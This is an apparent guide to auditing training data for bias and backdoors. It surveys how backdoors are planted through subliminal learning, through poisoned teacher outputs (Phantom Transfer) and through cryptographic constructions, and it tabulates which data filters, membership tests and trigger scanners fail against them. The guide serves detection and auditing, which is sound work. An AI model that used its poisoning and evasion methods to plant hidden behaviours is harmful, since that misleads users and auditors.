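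Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs can produce a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher model had written for other users without those instructions. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned someone else, although no training example contained a German word.

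In the original experiments, the effect appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Nature Asia's summary notes that the traits were also simple and that the cause is still unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for auditors of pretraining data than for auditors of fine-tuning data.

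An auditor of such data would do better to ask which model generated the numbers, which model that model was based on, and what instructions it had. Reading the numbers more carefully won't help, because they don't mean anything.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, since revised), Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to a realistic set of 52,000 questions and answers, then tried to detect the result. The attack makes a model favour a target such as the United Kingdom. The answers seem intended only to teach the model to be brief. One explains an API, a connection between programs, as "A software intermediary."

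The main experiments used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as student models. Unlike the original effect, this one passed between unrelated models, for example from a Gemma teacher to GPT-4.1. The students often named the target as their favourite after training on the poisoned data, but almost never did after training on a clean version.

The researchers tested 11 defences that work on the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. Some defences had help that no real auditor would have. One reviewer received a full description of the attack and its target, and one classifier had trained on examples of the same poison it was meant to detect. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target after each defence.

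| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a random tenth | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, general reference data | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, clean version as reference | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Reviewer without a description of the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Reviewer with a full description | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
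| Rewriting every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a more robust spectral method | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, which looks for outliers | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so it has a margin of error of up to 14 points, and most of the differences from the control could be due to chance. Rewriting more than halved the effect for three of the four targets, which is a larger change than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. But it didn't eliminate the effect for any target, and it didn't reduce it for the United Kingdom.

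The flags were not useful evidence of poisoning. The reviewer with the full description flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target, while the reviewer without it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

The test was harder on some methods than a real audit would be. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, whereas clustering and spectral signatures look for a minority that differs from a clean majority. The researchers also took the representations from a general-purpose model for comparing sentences, not from the model they were training. These methods failed on this attack, but that is weak evidence about how they would do on a few hundred marked examples in an otherwise clean dataset. The researchers did not formally test whether people reading the data would notice something that the automated methods missed.

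### When the share of poisoned data matters

Draganov and colleagues also found that the effect of their attack depended on the share of poisoned data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that theirs did not. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as strong an effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The two findings are compatible because the attacks differ. Clean data don't contradict the clear signal from a rare trigger, but they do dilute a faint general preference.

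The type of question also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers, the model named the target more than half the time when those answers were to open-ended questions, but less than 20% of the time when they were to moderately open-ended ones. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first at open-ended answers from any supplier or model that wrote a large part of the fine-tuning data.

However, adding clean data does not reliably prevent backdoors. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were. The version of Phantom Transfer with a trigger, which used half poisoned and half clean data, made models favour Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. It also survived rewriting and the fully informed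 reviewer.

### What audits of the trained model added

Draganov and colleagues conclude that searching the data is not enough, and they want developers to also check provenance and audit the finished model, including its internal activity. In the auditing game described earlier, the successful team likewise had both the training data and the weights.

Their own audits of the finished models had mixed results. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as a clean one. Asking direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, worked better. A judge reported that "something is off" in 100% of these tests on models with the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests on the clean model. A third method, starting an answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and letting the model continue, gave inconsistent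 results. The last two methods were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Comparing a model with its earlier version may work better for some attacks. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses that comparison to find poisoning that affects a whole type of task and has no trigger phrase.

The recommended combination is sensible, but these experiments don't show that it would catch a well-hidden backdoor. The provenance check might have the best chance against Phantom Transfer, because the signal came from the teacher's instructions, which the supplier would have had even though the dataset didn't contain them. An auditor could ask for the logs of how a model generated the answers, although a dishonest supplier could falsify them.

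### Backdoors that are not in the data

A model can have a backdoor even if every training example is clean. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key for changing a few minor digits in any application so that the classifier approves it.

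They prove two main results, one of which concerns an auditor with black-box access. A dishonest trainer can add to any classifier a hidden check based on digital signatures, which computers use to verify who sent a message. Only someone with the secret key can write an input that passes the check. Without the key, an auditor can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. An auditor who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

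The other result applies even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It concerns a simple kind of network that classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) ).

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training then sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution that depends on a secret key. Adding the key to any input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the sign of the sum and therefore the decision.

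According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart, even given the weights, the data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for encryption that should resist quantum computers. A similar result for another simple network assumes instead that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

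*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box result covers only networks with a single layer of random weights, and that extending it to arbitrary networks has so far required cryptographic tools that are too slow to use. These theorems therefore don't show that every modern language model could contain a backdoor that an auditor with the weights can't detect. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also identify a weakness in the construction with cosines: someone without the key can find changes to an input that work at least as well as the key holder's.

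Bogdanov and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor in deeper networks if the first layer is random and stays fixed during training and the later layers don't distort distances too much. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. The backdoored model is statistically so close to an honest one that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. Only the random numbers in the first layer differ from those in an honest run, while the training data and every later step of training are the same. The threat is also becoming more practical, since *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the 2022 method.

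These theorems don't apply to an outsider who posts text on the web, because they can't choose the developer's random numbers. But if the auditor suspects the provider or a contractor that trained the model, a clean dataset doesn't clear it, even with proof that training used exactly that dataset.

A backdoor that comes only from poisoned labels is easier to investigate. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't use such labels to install a rule that nobody else could feasibly learn. The training procedure had to learn the rule from labelled examples, so an auditor with the weights and an equal number of such examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The proof covers learning the full rule behind a trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and the auditor first has to find representative examples. But an auditor with the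 training data already has the attacker's examples, even if they don't yet know which ones they are.

Someone other than the trainer has to control the random numbers to rule out tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them honestly, or that several independent servers generate them together. Proof of training data, the checking method described earlier, already calculates a model's starting parameters from a seed. The auditor could contribute a random number to that seed, but only before training starts. Inspecting the random numbers used for an existing model won't help, because tampered numbers can look just like honestly drawn ones.

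## Auditing when the data are withheld

If a provider refuses to show its training data and no law compels it to, the auditor has only the finished model. The auditor can still query the model to find out whether it treats groups differently, but has to infer what data the model was trained on, and whether it has a backdoor, from its behaviour or weights.

### Was this document in the training data?

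Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. An auditor could use it to check whether a language model was trained on a website full of racist posts, or on documents already identified as poisoned. It works only on documents the auditor already has, so it can't show what else is in the data or which groups are missing.

The score is usually the model's loss on the document. As in proof of training data, an unusually low loss means that the model predicts the text well, which suggests that it was trained on the document. But any language model predicts a standard legal disclaimer well, whether or not it was trained on that particular copy. The auditor therefore compares the loss with that of a reference model, a similar model trained on other data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language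 Models* (2026) explains that if both models predict the text well, the text is just easy to predict. If only the audited model does, it may have memorised the text.

LiRA, one of the strongest methods, uses many reference models. The auditor trains each one on a random half of a large pool of documents, so about half of the models have seen any given document. This produces two distributions of losses, and the auditor calculates

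Λ = p(loss | model saw the document) / p(loss | model did not see it)

for the loss of the audited model. A ratio well above 1 favours membership, and the auditor chooses the threshold at which to flag a document. The true positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both.

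### Test sets that gave the answer away

Early tests on language models seemed promising, but in one popular test set, WikiMIA, a program could separate members from non-members without knowing anything about a model's training, because the two groups came from different years. The members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members were pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published method found 43.2% of the members with a false positive rate of 5%. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built a classifier that looked only at the words in each page, and it found 94.7%.

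Das and colleagues tried to tell members (documents in the training data) from non-members without using the model, and beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined. In one test set, the members were research articles from February 2023 and the non-members were from March 2023. The two groups differed even though they were only a month apart, partly because OpenAI released GPT-4 that March and researchers began to mention it. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) also reports strong mismatches between members and non-members in test sets that researchers assembled after a model's release, and recommends splitting documents at random instead. Before relying on a membership test, an auditor should try to tell the members in its test set from the non-members without using the model.

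### What stronger attacks achieve

The poor results might only have meant that the methods were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They pretrained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in each attack. When a model saw each document once, as is typical, LiRA's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For one model, ten passes through the data raised the AUROC to 0.80, so LiRA may work better on fine-tuning data that a developer repeats many times.

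Half of the documents in the pool were members of the training set. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores were members. Changing the random order of training could also flip the prediction for a single document.

No ordinary auditor could pretrain 128 copies of a leading model. The 2026 training-free method avoids this by focusing on the words that a model predicts wrongly, where membership leaves a stronger signal. But *Excess Separability* (2026), which reviews earlier research, concludes that the true signal is small when members and non-members come from the same source. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that this is because a document used once in training leaves little trace among so many others, and because many non-members closely resemble members.

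Near-duplicates are a particular problem in a dispute. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor who uses a membership inference test to persuade a judge that a company trained on sensitive records. The company can respond by running the test on similar records it never used, which the test will often flag too. They conclude that these tests can identify the kind of record a model memorised, but not reliably the exact record.

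### Why most hits may be false

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 candidate documents and the provider trained on 10 of them. A test that detects 20% of the documents used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 2 true hits and about 10 false ones, so only one flagged document in six was in the training data. If the provider had trained on 500 of the 1,000, the same test would produce 100 true hits and 5 false ones. The auditor therefore needs other evidence of how many candidates the provider is likely to have used.

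A rate of 20% is also optimistic. Among the test sets that Das and colleagues examined, the best published result at a false positive rate of 1% was 18.8%. Their own classifier scored 55.1% on the same set without using the model.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, raise the more basic objection that an auditor can't establish the false positive rate for a commercial model. The auditor would have to train the model many times without the document and count how often the test still flagged it. Using newer documents to measure the rate would bring back the problem with WikiMIA.

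### Pooling many weak signals

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. The auditor calculates membership scores for many documents in the collection and compares them with scores for similar documents that the developer could not have used. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combined several kinds of score and tested the method on Pythia-12B, a model with public training data. With 1,000 data points, the method distinguished training data from validation data with p-values below 0.1. That threshold would be too lax for an accusation, since it allows a false alarm in one test out of ten.

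Pooling can make a very weak signal useful. Suppose the scores of members are higher by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, which is equivalent to an AUROC of only about 0.55. With n documents in each set, the expected difference is

0.18 × √(n/2)

standard errors. For 50 documents per set this is 0.9, which could easily be chance. For 1,000 it is 4.0, which chance would produce only about once in 30,000 tests.

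Any other difference between the two sets grows in the same way. If the comparison documents are slightly newer or less polished, and this alone shifts the scores by 0.18 standard deviations, the test will falsely implicate a developer who used neither set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that owners rarely have a matching set in reserve. It proposes generating artificial documents in the same style and correcting for the difference between natural and artificial text. The auditor could check the match by running the same test on an older model that can't have seen either set. If the test is also positive for that model, the comparison is unfair.

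According to Zhang and colleagues, even an author's unpublished drafts may be a poor comparison for the published version. Other people quote and discuss the published version, so a model can learn its contents even if the developer never copied it. Dataset inference is most convincing when the owner split a collection at random before publication and kept one part secret. It then supports a claim about the published part as a whole, although the model may still have learned that part's contents from quotations.

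Data owners can prepare better evidence by marking their documents in advance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The auditor later ranks all one billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never learned from the article, the probability that the real number is among the k lowest is at most

k / 1,000,000,000,

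or one in a million for k = 1,000. This works without a reference model. *LexiMark* (2025) marks text by substituting words. In its tests, 50 marked records from the suspect collection and 50 that the model had not seen were enough for a p-value below 0.05, even when the developer had used only 35% of the collection. A public body that supplies records for training could add such marks before handing them over. It is too late to do this for models that already exist.

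If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is also good evidence that it trained on the text. Failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that it did not, because text used in training can be very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues calculated that extracting even the easiest of the training examples their attack had identified would take about 230,000 attempts.

### Scanning open weights for a trigger

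Open weights let an auditor search for a backdoor without any poisoned examples. In a classifier with only a few labels, the auditor can use trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give many inputs the same label. A language model is much harder to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, and the auditor doesn't know what behaviour the trigger should produce. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), searches for the trigger and the behaviour together tend to oscillate without converging.

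A scanner called BAIT looks for the planted answer instead. It assumes that a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token of that answer, will complete the rest without the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that reconstructs the trigger itself:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects its output under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
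2. It finds fragments of text that recur in the output.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment largely separately from the question, becomes unusually certain of its next words, and departs from its normal answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if at least one changes the answers enough.

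The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. It detected more backdoors than BAIT on most of the models both methods scanned. The table also includes the results of a later test by Sun and colleagues.

| Models scanned | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: backdoor with a fixed answer | 36 of 41 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: backdoor that produces insecure code | 5 of 6 |
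| Bullwinkel and colleagues: clean models | 0 of 13 |
| Sun and colleagues: backdoor with a trigger | 2 of 4 |
| Sun and colleagues: poisoned on one type of task, with no trigger | 0 of 18 |

The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer and recommends using it alongside other defences.

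Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need memorised examples. The auditor takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's internal activity. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In tests on 518 groups of prompts, the relevant groups ranked well above chance. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a real auditor might have none. A person must also judge whether the highest-ranked prompts reveal anything wrong.

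An auditor may know the harmful behaviour but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the behaviour to triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. If the auditor already suspects a particular trigger, the model's internal activity is more informative. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

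### Localize-and-Detect

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. For example, an attacker might add examples to the fine-tuning data that make a model mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short poem. Localize-and-Detect, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for this kind of poisoning without access to the fine-tuning data or the weights. The auditor must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and the base model it started from, and see the probabilities of at least the five most likely next tokens.

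The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The auditor gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks, such as writing verse or dialogue. At each point in a text, the two models assign probabilities p and q to the possible next tokens. With m = (p + q)/2, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The three tasks with the highest average go to the second stage.

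Harmless fine-tuning changes a model too, so the second stage examines what the model writes. The auditor collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks and looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. The method raises an alarm if any such word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

Sun and colleagues tested a method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 108 of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It identified the poisoned task in 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers on the poisoned task, it identified the task in 45.

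The scan also flagged one of 30 clean models, which had learned to write "make sure" when it summarised dialogues. If an auditor scanned 1,000 fine-tuned models and 10 carried a successful attack, the scan would, at these rates, find 8 or 9 of them and raise about 33 false alarms, so someone must read the flagged phrases before accusing anyone.

The method can miss a poisoned task that is not on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It was also less accurate when the clean fine-tuning data covered more tasks. In a test of 12 models, it correctly identified 8 when the clean examples came from 20 tasks, but at most 2 when they came from 40 or 100. Passing ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the number back to 8, but generating answers took about three times as much computation.

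Having the weights did not help. Comparing the models' hidden states placed the right task in the top three for 25 of the Llama models, while using next-token probabilities did so for 73. An auditor negotiating with a reluctant provider should therefore ask for the base model and token probabilities before pursuing the weights.

### How to word a finding after a refusal

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend stating how confident the auditor is in each claim and recording which evidence was out of reach. For the hiring classifier, the report might replace the statements on the left with those on the right:

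| Too strong | Supportable |
|---|---|
| "The training data are biased." | "From 4 to 8 May, version 3.1 recommended 40% of men and 25% of equally qualified women. The provider did not supply the data needed to test whether they caused the gap." |
| "The classifier does not discriminate against older people." | "The auditor sent 50 applications from people over sixty, too few to rule out a substantial difference." |
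| "The provider is hiding biased data." | "On 2 May, the provider refused to supply a random sample through a secure connection, citing trade secrets." |

If a trigger scan of a language model finds nothing, the auditor should likewise say which kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect and how many it missed in published tests. Otherwise, the result would seem to show that the model has no backdoor. When reporting a finding from dataset inference, the auditor should name the collection and explain how the comparison documents were chosen, without claiming that the model was trained on any particular document.

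The provider may also change the model during or after the audit without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise keeping timestamped transcripts and the reported version number. They want providers to supply verifiable records that link each answer to the exact model version and settings that produced it, but the EU AI Act does not yet define such a mechanism. Until one exists, the auditor can run the same queries at the beginning and end of the audit. A marked change in the answers suggests that the model or its settings have changed, but identical answers don't rule out a change.

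A refusal is evidence of bad data only if providers with bad data refuse more often than others do:

odds after refusal = odds before × P(refuse | bad data) / P(refuse | good data).

An ordinary refusal to share training data is weak evidence of a serious fault, because most companies guard their data. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of such a fault at 20%. If 90% of providers with faulty data would refuse, but so would 80% of those with sound data, a refusal raises the chance only to 22%.

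The terms of the request can change how much an auditor can infer from a refusal. Suppose the auditor offers to run an agreed program on the provider's own computers and receive only totals, and only 30% of providers with sound data would refuse. A refusal would then raise the chance that the data are unsound from 20% to 43%. These percentages are invented, and an auditor will seldom know the real ones, but they illustrate why it is worth offering the least intrusive test before drawing any conclusion. The audit report should describe the offer and the provider's reasons for refusing so that readers can judge them.

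A market surveillance authority can treat refusal of a valid demand under Article 74(12) as a breach, so it can act without this calculation or a guess about what the data contain.
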